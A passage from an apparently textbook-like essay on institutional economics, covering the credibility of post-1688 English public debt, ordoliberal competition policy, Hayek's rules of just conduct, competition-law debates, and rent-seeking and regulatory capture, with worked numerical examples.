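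After removing James II, Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on new terms. The Crown could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which represented people with wealth to lend. Parliament could also audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons why the king kept to these limits. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, Charles I and James II, so the threat of removal was believable. In return for his concessions, William also got enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, which left him richer than he would have been as an absolute king.

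Parliament might have started plundering in the king's place, and North and Weingast admit that its motives were no nobler than his. But a grant of public money now needed the agreement of several parties, because only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it. The royal machinery for overriding property rights had been gone since 1641, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. The Whigs, the commercially minded party that dominated the new regime, also wanted the courts left alone.

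The Bank of England, founded in 1694, gave the king more to lose by defaulting. A king who cheats one of a thousand separate lenders may still be able to borrow from the other 999, but if all his loans pass through one bank, he risks losing all his credit. In *Central Banks at War*, Poast (2015) finds support for this mechanism in data from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when governments with a central bank borrowed more cheaply than those without one.

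North and Weingast's evidence is what happened to public borrowing:

| Date | Government debt | Interest on selected loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6 to 30%, short-term |
| 1694–95 | £8.4 million | 8 to 14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |
| 1739–40 | £47.4 million | 3% |

Government debt rose from between 2 and 3 per cent of national output to about 40 per cent in nine years. A borrower who suddenly wants far more money would normally have to pay a higher interest rate. The rate fell instead, so North and Weingast infer that lenders now thought the government much less likely to cheat them.

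### Did lenders believe the promise?

The timing in the table fits this inference poorly. In 1693, five years after the Revolution, the government was paying 14 per cent, and the rate took about four decades to fall to 3. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that interest rates stayed high and volatile during those decades, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Their later chapter, *Institutions, deficits, and wars*, finds across several countries and periods that wars affect borrowing costs, while reforms usually don't in the short run. Lenders may need years of good conduct before they trust a new constitution. That would support part of North and Weingast's case, but it would also mean that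 reputation explains much of what they attributed to institutions.

Private rates are a problem for their broader claim that the settlement made everyone's property safer. If owners had feared confiscation before 1688, buyers should have paid less for land and earned a higher return. In a 1996 study of returns on land and rent charges, the economic historian Gregory Clark found no marked change at the Revolution. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, used the account books of the Corporation of London, the City's governing body, to show that its borrowing costs fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century. They had briefly reached 4 per cent by 1680, matching Amsterdam's, well before Parliament bound the king.

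Cheap credit was clearly possible before the new constitution, but this doesn't show that the Crown was as trustworthy as the Corporation. Sussman thinks the Corporation borrowed more cheaply because lenders trusted it more, which is close to North and Weingast's own reasoning. Even so, the Corporation stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt in 1683.

Parliament's veto protects lenders only if the people who hold it care about lenders. In *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), the political scientist David Stasavage argued that the government's credit depended on the Whigs, who had close ties to London finance, and that borrowing became reliably cheap only once they dominated politics after 1715. If he is right, creditors were watching the party in power more closely than the constitution. This fits the theory of self-enforcing rules quite well, but it also suggests that the English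 constitution may work less well in a country without a party of creditors.

Others doubt that anyone designed the result. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) attributes the Revolution to the rise of agrarian capitalism and of elites who could make a living without royal favour. The subtitle of Murrell's *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* (2009) calls the English Bill of Rights insignificant. Murrell contrasts North and Weingast's picture of deliberate design with Friedrich Hayek's view that the late seventeenth-century changes summed up what had already happened.

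Some recent historians, whom Sussman summarizes, reverse the argument. They think the Revolution mattered because it let Parliament transfer rights in land efficiently, so owners could put the land to better use. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* notes that bills often failed before 1688 because the monarch cut sessions short. Afterwards, Parliament met every year and passed thousands of acts. In this account, the settlement strengthened the state at least as much as it restrained it.

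North and Weingast's strongest evidence is still the amount people lent the government. Neither Clark's nor Sussman's figures explain how its debt could grow from £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million nine years later. Better taxation explains some of the growth, since lenders care about a borrower's ability to pay as well as his willingness. But Parliament voted those taxes in return for control over how the king spent them, so we can't tell from the English evidence alone how much each contributed. North and Weingast themselves warned that it is tempting to claim too much.

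### How long constitutions last

Most attempts to bind a government don't last as long as the English one. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, uses data on national constitutions written since 1789 and finds that a typical one survives less than twenty years. If Hardin is right that it is very hard for people to switch from one constitution to another, many of these constitutions can never have done much to coordinate people.

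Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions tend to last longer when more groups take part in making them, when they are easier to amend and when they are more detailed. All three findings make sense if a constitution has to enforce itself. Groups that helped write the rules have more reason to defend them, and detail helps them recognize a breach. When the balance of power shifts, amendment lets them adjust the terms, as the two commanders with their ports had to do, without starting over. The finding about detail is the most surprising, because the United States Constitution is short and old.

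These are correlations, and a country whose groups already get along may find it easier both to write an inclusive constitution and to keep it. A document's age is also a poor measure of whether anyone obeys it. A dictator may leave a constitution in force for decades because it doesn't get in his way, and a government that obeys its constitution may have to replace it to do something new.

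## What kind of rules make market competition serve others?

Even where a constitution protects people's money from the king and courts enforce promises between strangers, people can still agree not to compete. In the 1890s a group of wood-pulp makers in Saxony agreed to sell only through a joint office. One of them sold outside it, and the association sued him for the penalty in their contract. On 4 February 1897 the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, ruled for the association. Cartels, groups of sellers who agree on prices or output, could now use the courts to punish members who broke the agreement.

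In *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, first published in German in 1949, Eucken (2006) asks why three bakers in a thirteenth-century town should compete when they could come to an agreement. Suppose a loaf costs 4 pence to bake and the town buys 120 − 10*p* loaves a day at a price of *p* pence. If the bakers compete, the price falls to about 4 pence and they sell 80 loaves a day. If they agree on a price of 8 pence, they sell 40 loaves and share a daily profit of 160 pence, or about 53 each. The townspeople lose 240 pence a day, because they pay 160 more for the loaves they still buy and give up 40 loaves that were worth 80 more to them than they cost to bake.

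Each baker is tempted to cheat, because by charging 7.50 he could sell 45 loaves and make 157.50 that day, about 104 more than his share. A contract with a penalty of 200 removes the temptation if a court will enforce it. This penalty works like the two farmers' fine, but the farmers' rule made everyone it affected better off, while the bakers' contract benefits the three bakers at the expense of townspeople who never signed it.

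### Why not leave cartels alone?

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard saw nothing wrong with such contracts, since he regarded a cartel as voluntary cooperation among producers, as legitimate as any sale, even if its only purpose was to restrict output. Viktor Vanberg's *The Freiburg School* (2004) contrasts this with Buchanan's view that defending agreements in restraint of trade as if they were ordinary exchanges is a "libertarian blunder". Vanberg's *Democracy, Citizen Sovereignty and Constitutional Economics* (2006) holds that agreement is the test of mutual gain in markets too. By that test, the bakers' contract is evidence that the bakers gain, but not that their customers do.

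Courts could also refuse to enforce cartel contracts without making them a crime. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, preferred roughly this, with damages for anyone a cartel tried to coerce. Whether this prevents cartels depends on the number of sellers. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a baker's future share of the cartel's profits is worth 480. If the others would respond to a breach by competing from then on, he won't give up that share to gain 104 for one day. Three bakers can therefore keep the price at 8 without a court to enforce their agreement. If eleven bakers shared the same profit, each would have only about 131 to lose and 143 to gain, and the cartel would collapse. So the ruling of 1897 mattered most in trades with many sellers, and a town with three bakers needs a stronger rule than a refusal to enforce cartel contracts.

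### Setting the order without directing the process

Walter Eucken and two jurists, Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth, began working on this problem together at the University of Freiburg in the 1930s. Their approach became known as ordoliberalism, after *ordo*, the Latin word for order. They thought that nineteenth-century governments had made one basic mistake by letting private parties settle the rules of the game as well as play within them. In Böhm's view, a country's choice of a competitive economy binds everyone, and a few players can't contract out of it. Großmann-Doerth worried about the "self-made law" of business, the standard terms through which trade associations replaced much of the ordinary law of sale with clauses that favoured their members.

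Eucken argued, in a formula Vanberg (2015) quotes, that the state should shape the forms of economic order but not steer the economic process. For example, the state shapes the order when it forbids all steelmakers to fix prices together, but steers the process when a minister sets the price of steel. The Freiburg scholars called the first kind of policy *Ordnungspolitik*, and Böhm compared it to tending a park, which soon runs wild without a gardener, though nobody constructs it like a machine.

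They had a political reason as well as an economic one. Böhm called competition "the most magnificent and most ingenious instrument of deprivation of power in history", because a seller whose customers can leave has little power over them. He also saw that everyone wants others to face competition but wants to be exempt himself. Suppose ten trades could each win protection that gives each of its members 6 and takes 1 from each person in the other nine trades. Each trade wants protection, but if all ten get it, everyone gains 6, loses 9 and ends up 3 worse off than under competition.

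### What fails without each of Eucken's principles

Eucken listed conditions that a competitive order needs to work. *Walter Eucken's Principles of Economic Policy Today* (van Suntum, Böhm and colleagues, 2011) gives seven of these "constitutive" principles and four "regulating" principles that correct the remaining defects.

The first requirement is a working price system. Producers use prices to judge what is scarce, and in the bakers' town bread looks twice as scarce as it is. Eucken wanted governments to judge every economic measure by its effect on the price system. He objected to turnover taxes, for example, because taxing every sale encourages firms to merge with their suppliers to pay less tax.

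Without stable money, prices also move for reasons unrelated to scarcity. Banks create money when they lend, and that money disappears when borrowers repay, so a surge in lending can make a bad investment look profitable. According to van Suntum and colleagues, Eucken favoured tying the currency to a bundle of commodities and having banks hold reserves against all their deposits.

Markets must also be open to newcomers. If a government bans new machine-tool factories, the existing ones may still compete, but capital and labour can't move into the trade when buyers want more machines. The owners then earn rents that new entrants would have competed away. Private firms can close a market too, as when a syndicate stops anyone from opening an aluminium mill. Eucken thought patents had done much the same, citing Telefunken's patents on radio tubes. He suggested making patent owners license their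 inventions to all serious applicants for a reasonable fee. He objected less to moderate tariffs, which act like added distance between countries, but he noted that they help domestic firms form a cartel by keeping foreign rivals out.

Private property spreads economic power among many owners. When the state owns an industry, it regulates itself, and Eucken recalled that the German state had held back motor transport to protect its railway. Freedom of contract lets owners act on what they know, but Eucken would not let people use contracts to abolish others' freedom to compete.

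Liability means that whoever takes the profits also bears the losses. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 150. On average it loses 25, so a fully liable owner refuses it. If the law lets him lose no more than 20 and makes his creditors bear the rest, he expects to gain 40 and accepts. For this reason, Eucken wanted majority shareholders to be fully liable. The last principle is constancy of policy. A mill that takes ten years to pay for itself is a poor investment if the tariff may change next spring, so people who can't predict the rules build less or insist on quick returns.

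These principles depend on one another, which Law & Liberty counts as a principle in itself. For example, opening a market achieves little if the firms in it can legally divide it among themselves.

One of the regulating principles concerns incomes. Even fair competition can leave some people so rich that producers make luxuries while others lack necessities, so Eucken supported a progressive income tax. Another concerns costs that a producer imposes on others. Eucken's example was the destruction of North American forests. A third concerns labour markets in which falling wages make poor families work longer, which pushes wages down further. He would accept a minimum wage in such markets.

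The fourth concerns monopolies that remain because one plant can supply a whole market more cheaply than several. Eucken wanted an independent office, subject only to the law, to break up avoidable monopolies and make unavoidable ones behave as if they faced competition. The unavoidable ones would have to serve every customer on equal terms and charge the cost of the last unit produced. But in the industries this rule is meant for, that price doesn't cover total costs. Suppose a gasworks spends 1,000 a year on its pipes and 3 on each unit of gas, and sells 500 units at a price of 3. It takes in 1,500, spends 2,500 and goes bankrupt unless taxpayers cover the difference.

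Eucken knew that supervision had failed in Germany, which had tried to control cartels since 1923. *Cartel Control* (1946), a Yale Law Journal article that he cites, calls the effort "a record of failure" in its subtitle. It contrasts those who would supervise cartels for the public good with those who would prohibit them to preserve economic freedom. Eucken thought that Germany's officials had faced an impossible job because tax, trade and company law kept producing new monopolies with the political influence to resist control. He thought an office with only a few gasworks and railways to watch would have a better chance. That is plausible, but it means the office would work best in a country with few monopolies, which has less need of it.

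### Winning by serving customers

The Freiburg scholars' most useful idea is probably their distinction between performance competition, in which a firm can gain only by serving its customers better, and impediment competition, in which it gains by stopping rivals from serving them. Eucken compared the first to a race and the second to a fight.

Suppose one of the bakers buys an oven that cuts his cost to 3 pence a loaf, and he lowers his price. The law should permit this, even though his rival loses customers and may have to close. Suppose instead that he pays the only miller in the valley to refuse the rival flour. The rival may again have to close, but the law should forbid this because the townspeople get no cheaper bread and will probably pay more once he has gone. The harm to the rival is the same in both cases, so a court has to look at how the first baker won rather than whether the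 rival suffered.

Eucken had a second standard, complete competition, in which no firm is large enough to influence the price. Vanberg thinks it fits badly with the rest of the programme because it is a standard for market outcomes, while performance competition is a standard for conduct. The two can conflict. If the baker's oven is good enough, he may supply the whole town without impeding anyone, and Eucken's office would then set his prices.

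### Hayek's rules of just conduct

Hayek gave a reason to prefer the standard of conduct in his 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He argued that competition is valuable because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. If we knew in advance which runner was fastest, we would not need to hold the race. An office that makes a monopolist behave "as if" he had rivals must therefore guess at the costs that real rivals would have discovered. It can check what the old oven costs to run, but it has no way to find out the running costs of an oven that a competitor would have invented.

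Hayek reasoned that if nobody can know the right outcome, the law shouldn't aim at one. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) he distinguished commands from rules of just conduct. A command, such as "Deliver forty sacks to the barracks by Friday," directs a particular person to serve a particular purpose. A rule of just conduct, such as "Nobody may take another's grain without consent," applies to an unknown number of people and future cases. It mostly prohibits actions and leaves people to choose their own ends. An army or a firm runs largely on commands because its members share a purpose. Millions of strangers don't share one, but they can still follow rules that let each of them know what the others may do.

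Vanberg (2017), in *Ordoliberalism and Ordnungspolitik*, restates Hayek's case for following such rules even when one seems to know better. A driver who stops at a red light ignores most of what he can see, including that the road is empty. But someone who tries to weigh everything also misses most of it, and doesn't know what he has missed. So one should compare how often each method goes wrong over many cases, rather than ask whether the rule gives the best result in this one.

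Hayek thought general rules could be numerous and strict. A ban on all phosphorus matches or all night work might be foolish, but he thought it compatible with a market because it binds every producer equally. Whether such a ban is worth having depends on its costs and benefits.

He tested a proposed rule by asking whether it could apply to everyone without contradicting the other rules that people live by. If the rule "Nobody may win away another's customers" applied to everyone, customers could never change bakers, which contradicts their freedom to buy where they like. The rule "Nobody may win customers by lying about the goods" passes the test. The test also leads to performance competition, since it protects a baker's shop and flour but gives him no right to his customers' business.

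### Rules that grow and rules that people choose

Eucken and Hayek were friends. Kolev and Horn (2022), who translated Eucken's talk at the founding meeting of the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947, find strong parallels between the two men's programmes. Eucken and Hayek differed more over where good rules come from. Eucken thought that people had to shape an economic order deliberately, while Hayek thought that customs and court decisions had mostly developed over centuries without anyone planning the result. In Hayek's account, groups that happened to adopt useful rules prospered, and others joined or imitated them. He thought a rule may therefore reflect experience that no living person could put into words, so a reformer who abolishes it because he sees no reason for it may do harm.

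Buchanan counted himself part of a broader Hayekian enterprise but said he disagreed with Hayek on important points, including this one. He saw no guarantee that rules would evolve to be good for the people who live under them. The two farmers' raiding, for example, was a stable pattern that nobody had designed, and it could have kept both of them poor for centuries. If a rule has lasted, people had reason to keep following it, but they might all have done better under a different one.

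Neither man held his position without exceptions. Hayek accepted that judges sometimes develop the law in a bad direction and that legislators must then correct it. In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he even designed a legislature that custom could not have produced, whose members would serve for fifteen years and whose voters would each vote once, at age 45.

Vanberg tries to combine Hayek's and Buchanan's views. In a 1986 article he argued that Hayek's theory doesn't explain why an individual would follow a rule that benefits his group if he could gain by breaking it. Evolution can improve rules only under certain conditions, such as people being free to imitate or leave, and those conditions are also rules that people can choose. He therefore treats an inherited rule as a conjecture that has survived some tests, and asks, as Buchanan did, whether it serves the common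 interests of the people who live under it.

This division of labour seems right, because most of the rules worth considering come from experience, and people's agreement is a better reason for keeping a rule than its survival. But the division doesn't settle how much weight to give an old rule whose purpose nobody can explain, which is the case Hayek cared about most.

### What generality leaves open

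Ronald Hamowy, a student of Hayek's, objected in 1961 that a law can meet all of Hayek's formal requirements and still be oppressive. A ban on leaving the country names no one, applies to everyone and is easy to know in advance. Hayek had conceded that general rules could be severe, but he relied on the safeguard that they also bind the people who make them. This safeguard helps with taxes and travel restrictions, which burden the lawmakers too. It offers little protection when a devout majority requires everyone to attend its church, because members of that majority already attend.

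The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which makes it a better knife whatever it is used for. A state that practised racial segregation could in principle have clearer and more reliable law than any democracy. Hayek could answer that segregation laws aren't general because they divide people into classes, but nearly every law does that, if only into buyers and sellers. Officials can also write a privilege in general words. Hayek's example was a German tariff of 1902 that set a special rate for brown or dappled cows reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month each summer above 800 metres. This description favoured Swiss cows without naming Switzerland.

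Hayek suggested separating acceptable classes from disguised privileges by asking whether people inside and outside the class would both approve of the distinction. The test is sensible, and segregation plainly fails it. But it requires agreement, which is Buchanan's standard, so Hayek's own standard depends on Buchanan's.

Requiring rules to be general also doesn't settle what property should include. A law could grant inventors patents for five years, for twenty years or not at all, and each version would apply equally to everyone. Hayek admitted at the 1947 meeting that "private property" and "freedom of contract" are only headings, and that the hard work begins with deciding what to put under them. Eucken disliked patents because of evidence about cartels in the chemical and electrical industries, and he could not have derived that view from the idea of a general rule.

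### Fixed rules or case-by-case analysis?

Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago doubted that a court could identify bad conduct by its form. Robert Bork and Richard Posner argued in the 1970s that many practices that look like impediments make production or distribution cheaper, so a court should ask in each case whether the practice harms consumers. Ahlborn and Grave (2006), both practising competition lawyers, make a related criticism in *Walter Eucken and Ordoliberalism*. They question how ordoliberal policy affects innovation and how it classifies practices such as tying (selling one product only together with another).

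Loyalty rebates, which Eucken wanted to prohibit, can shut out a rival that is as efficient as the market leader. Suppose a shop needs 100 cases of a drink at 10 each, and the leading brand takes 10 per cent off the whole order if the shop buys no other brand. The shop's customers insist on the leading brand for 70 of the cases, so a rival can compete for only 30. If the shop buys those 30 from the rival, it loses the rebate and pays 700 for the other 70. If it stays loyal, it pays 900 for all 100. The rival therefore has to sell its 30 cases for less than 200, or about 6.67 each. If a case costs 8 to make, an equally efficient rival would lose money on every case.

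If customers insist on the leading brand for only 20 cases, the rival can charge up to 8.75 for the other 80 and still make money. The rebate contract has the same form as before, but it is now an ordinary price cut, and banning it would make drinks more expensive.

European courts have moved from the first approach towards the second. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), the Court of Justice condemned a dominant firm's loyalty rebates largely because of their form. In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion, partly over similar rebates. The Court ruled in 2017 that judges had to examine Intel's evidence that an equally efficient rival could have competed. In 2024 it confirmed that the Commission had not proved its case on the rebates.

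The Chicago economists are right that a ban on all such rebates would catch some harmless ones. But Intel's case went on for fifteen years after the fine, and a small rival may not survive that long. Vanberg's question about the rate of mistakes applies here, provided we also count the harm from delay and from firms not knowing what the law allows. The answer probably differs by practice. Price-fixing by competitors is so rarely useful that a flat ban would lead to few mistakes, while rebates and tying vary too much for a flat ban.

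### Who runs the monopoly office?

Eucken thought a monopoly office as indispensable as a supreme court, and wanted it outside the economics ministry so that lobbyists couldn't influence it. Critics such as the political theorist Werner Bonefeld see an authoritarian streak in this. Ordoliberals called for a "strong state" in 1932, as the Weimar Republic was collapsing, and their successors have favoured rules and independent experts over elected politicians ever since. During the euro crisis, critics described the tradition as Germany's "iron cage".

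Vanberg replies that the Freiburg scholars used "strong state" to mean one whose constitution prevents it from handing out privileges. Eucken had argued in 1932 that the state grew weaker as its subsidies and tariffs multiplied, because interest groups took hold of it. The textual evidence supports Vanberg on what Eucken wanted the state to do, but it also supports the critics' point that an office lobbyists can't influence is hard for voters to influence too. Van Suntum and colleagues conclude that Eucken never satisfactorily explained who would protect the order against organized groups, which may also capture the office.

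### From Freiburg to Brussels

Ordoliberals clearly influenced German law. Van Suntum and colleagues trace the competition act of 1957 to Eucken's proposal for a monopoly agency. The ordoliberals' influence on European law is harder to establish. Ahlborn and Grave point out that Walter Hallstein, the first president of the European Commission, and Hans von der Groeben, its first competition commissioner, were close to the school. Ahlborn and Grave see the school's legacy in the relatively low market share at which a firm counts as dominant, in the "special responsibility" that dominant firms bear, and in the ban on excessive prices. The legal scholar Pinar Akman challenged this history in 2009. She examined drafting records of the 1957 Treaty of Rome and concluded that the negotiators cared mainly about efficiency and the exploitation of customers. Both accounts may be partly right, because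 officials and judges can read ordoliberal ideas into a treaty even if its drafters had other ideas in mind.

The argument has revived over the European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022. The Act imposes fixed duties on "gatekeepers", very large online platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's, and the Commission doesn't have to prove in each case that consumers were harmed. Supporters make an argument like Eucken's, that such duties keep markets open when private power could close them. Critics make the Chicago objection that some of the banned practices help users.

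Hayek's test raises a different difficulty. The Act presumes a firm is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the Commission's first list, in 2023, named six firms. A threshold is more general than a list of names, but the drafters had a good idea of which firms it would catch, as the German officials did with their rule about cows. Eucken could reply that his monopoly office was always meant to treat powerful firms differently, since only they can close a market. That justifies a special rule for them, but less clearly everything done under it. In 2025 the Commission told Apple in some detail how to make iPhones work with other companies' headphones and watches, which is close to directing the process.

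## What happens when players compete to change the rules?

Suppose one of the bakers in Eucken's medieval town has 100 pence to invest. A better oven would raise his profit by 20 pence a year. If he instead spends the money on dinners for the councillors, and they forbid anyone else to bake for sale, he gains 60 pence a year. The council's rules stay fixed only as long as nobody finds it worthwhile to change them, and this privilege pays three times as much as the oven. Economists call the second plan rent-seeking, which means spending resources to obtain or keep a privilege rather than to produce something.

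### What a transfer costs

Economists used to measure the cost of a monopoly by the trades it prevented. For the three bakers' cartel, this method counted only the 80 pence a day that the townspeople lost because the cartel baked fewer loaves. It left out the 160 pence they overpaid, because the bakers gained that money. Studies that used this method found very small costs for real tariffs and monopolies. Gordon Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), quotes the economist Robert Mundell's warning that someone would soon conclude from such results that economics had ceased to be important.

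Tullock replied by comparing a monopoly to theft. A burglar who takes 100 gains what his victim loses, so by the usual method burglary costs society nothing. But the burglar spends his nights planning, his victims buy locks and dogs, and none of this produces anything. Similarly, the bakers will spend money to win their 160 a day, and the townspeople may spend money to stop them.

To work out how much, Tullock later modelled rent-seeking as a lottery in which a player's chance of winning equals his share of all the money spent. Suppose *n* players compete for a prize worth *V*. If one of them spends *x* and the others together spend *S*, he expects to gain

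*V* × *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*.

He does best where one more unit of spending raises his expected winnings by exactly one unit:

*V* × *S*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1.

The players are alike, so each spends the same amount and *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*. The equation then gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and the players together spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a prize of 100:

| Players | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
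|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

More competitors mean more waste in this contest, whereas in a market they usually make bread cheaper. With ten players, almost nobody gains from the privilege, not even a player with a one-in-ten chance of winning it.

The waste also depends on how decisive spending is. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, raise each player's spending to a power *r*, which multiplies total spending by *r*. Two players spend 25 between them if *r* is one half. At the other extreme, the highest spender always wins, and even two players spend the whole prize on average. They can't rationally plan to spend more than that, but Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, show that two players in a contest of this type will by chance spend more than the prize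 about half the time. Players waste less when they value the privilege unequally. If it is worth 100 to one player and 20 to the other, they spend about 17 between them in the lottery model.

### Import licences in India and Turkey

Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) named rent-seeking and tried to measure it. In many poor countries at the time, nobody could import goods without a licence, and officials issued fewer licences than people wanted. Some governments shared out licences for materials according to each factory's capacity, so a manufacturer with idle machines might build another plant to get a larger share of the same imports. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, paid for trips there or hired officials' relatives.

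Krueger argued that bribery harms the economy, even though a bribe itself only moves money from an importer to an official, because people compete to become officials. To get these posts, they stay in education longer than their work requires or remain unemployed while they wait.

In her model, people leave farming to compete for licences until both pay equally well on average. If a licence carries a rent of 50 and a farmer earns 10, five people will compete for each licence, and the country loses the crops they would have grown, worth 50. The waste equals the rent, so one can estimate it from the value of the licences without observing any lobbying.

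Krueger based her Turkish estimate on a sample covering about a tenth of imports in 1968. The goods cost 1,443 million lira including duties, and wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. After allowing the wholesalers a 50 per cent markup, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, this came to about 15 per cent of national product. For India in 1964, she put total rents at 7.3 per cent of national income, about two thirds of it from import licences. The Indian figure is much rougher, since it relies on an official committee's report that licences were worth between one and five times their face value. She took 75 per cent of the value of imports as a cautious estimate of their value.

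Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out that the value of licences is only an upper bound on the waste from rent-seeking. Under Tullock's formula, two firms competing for a licence together waste half its value. The difference between rents and waste matters more in Mohammad and Whalley's *Rent Seeking in India* (1984), which also treats the two as equal and estimates them at 30 to 45 per cent of national product for 1980–81. It is hard to believe that Indians spent a third of their output seeking privileges, and the estimate more plausibly reflects what those privileges were worth to their holders.

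Krueger also feared that if people think the rich got rich through influence, they will distrust markets and vote for more controls, which create more licences to compete for.

### Where talented people go

In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), the economist William Baumol examined how this affects the careers of able people. He argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people do. A productive entrepreneur might start a mill, an unproductive one might win a lawsuit over someone else's mill, and a destructive one might raise an army and burn the mill down. The rules determine which of these people gets rich. North made the same point about pirates, but Baumol looked for evidence in history.

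In Rome, a man of good family could respectably become rich from land, from lending or from governing a province. Trade was a disgrace, as Baumol repeats in a later book (excerpted in Cafe Hayek, 2026), so the Romans left it to freed slaves and their sons, who hoped to earn enough to get out of it. In imperial China, the surest route to wealth was to pass the civil service examinations and profit from office, while officials might confiscate a merchant's fortune. In early medieval Europe, noblemen's younger sons looked for land and plunder in war. Baumol thought that more ambition went into building and water mills when kings and the Church restrained private warfare.

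Baumol chose these cases, so they illustrate his thesis but don't test it. China is a difficult case for the thesis because the examinations expanded under the Song dynasty (960–1279), when trade and iron-making also boomed. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny compared countries statistically and found that those with a larger share of engineering students grew faster, while those with a larger share of law students grew more slowly. This is consistent with Baumol's thesis, but a growing industry also attracts people to engineering, and lawyers draft contracts as well as fight over them.

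*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) provides better evidence by matching Italian firms with data on which of them employed local politicians. Firms that led their markets were more likely than their rivals to have such connections and less likely to innovate. Connected firms grew in revenue and employment but not in productivity. This pattern fits the example of the baker with 100 pence to invest, though firms with few new ideas may also be more likely to seek political connections.

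### Why small groups beat large ones

A tariff on sugar might cost each of 10 million households $2 a year and give each of ten growers $1.5 million. The country would be $5 million worse off, yet the tariff would probably pass. A household that spent an evening writing to its representative would give up more than it could save, while a single grower could pay for a $1 million campaign and still come out ahead. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than big groups with small ones. Small groups can also see which members haven't paid their share.

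In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson extended this to whole economies. He used the term "distributional coalition" for a group organized to enlarge its share of income rather than total income. If its members earn 1 per cent of national income, they bear only 1 per cent of any loss they cause, so they gain from a law that brings them $1 even if it costs the country $90. A union federation whose members earn a third of national income would oppose that law, because its members would bear $30 of the loss. Olson therefore expected narrow groups to do far more harm than broad, "encompassing" ones, such as the Swedish trade union federation.

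Coalitions take a long time to form but rarely dissolve. Olson thought that a stable country therefore accumulates more of them each decade, until they slow its decisions, block new methods and reduce its growth. This is usually called institutional sclerosis. Defeat and occupation had destroyed many coalitions in Germany and Japan, which boomed after 1945, while Britain kept its coalitions and lagged behind. Olson also found that American states grew more slowly the longer they had been free to accumulate coalitions.

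Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, counted more than 50 tests of Olson's theory and reported that economic historians gave his book a decidedly mixed reception. Their doubts are understandable. A bombed country grows quickly while it rebuilds, whatever happened to its lobbies, and low wages and new air conditioning, as well as defeat in the Civil War, may explain growth in the southern states. Knack and Keefer (1997) compared 29 market economies and found no clear relation between membership in associations and growth. But membership is a poor measure of a coalition's power, since by Olson's own logic ten sugar growers can have more influence than a million motorists. Japan's long stagnation after 1990 is what Olson would have predicted, but a banking crisis and an ageing population explain it too. Olson's account of why small groups win influence seems much more secure than his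 account of why nations decline.

### Regulation that the regulated want

A rule that restrains an industry can be worth as much to it as a subsidy. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. His best example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Any firm would like its rivals kept out, but only a government can bar them by law. Economists call it capture when those a rule or regulator was meant to constrain come to control it.

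Regulatory capture doesn't always last. Congress began deregulating the airlines in 1978, although most of them objected, and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board. Stigler's theory explains the forty years of protection better than it explains deregulation.

Simeon Djankov and co-authors tested the idea more widely in *The Regulation of Entry* (2002). They recorded what someone had to do to open an ordinary small firm legally in 85 countries. Canada required 2 procedures and the Dominican Republic 21. The official minimum time ran from 2 business days in Australia and Canada to 152 in Madagascar. They found that countries with more procedures had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not the safer products or cleaner water that would be expected if the procedures protected the public. More democratic governments had lighter regulation.

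They concluded that politicians and officials gained most, since every form gives somebody a chance to ask for money. *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* (2018) explains that insiders can change rules more easily than anyone else, so they can collect money both by threatening to restrict a permit and by offering to loosen one. In Stigler's account the airline pays for rules that keep competitors out, while here the official imposes the restriction first and then sells relief from it.

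The comparison can't prove that the forms caused the corruption, because a badly run state may produce both. A cleaner test comes from Portugal, which in 2005 began to open one-stop offices where people could register a firm within an hour. Branstetter, Lima and colleagues (2014) found that more firms and jobs followed, but that the additional firms were mostly small, in simple trades, and less likely to survive their first two years. The old rules had kept people from starting firms, but few of those people would have started firms that transformed the economy.

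### Why is there so little money in politics?

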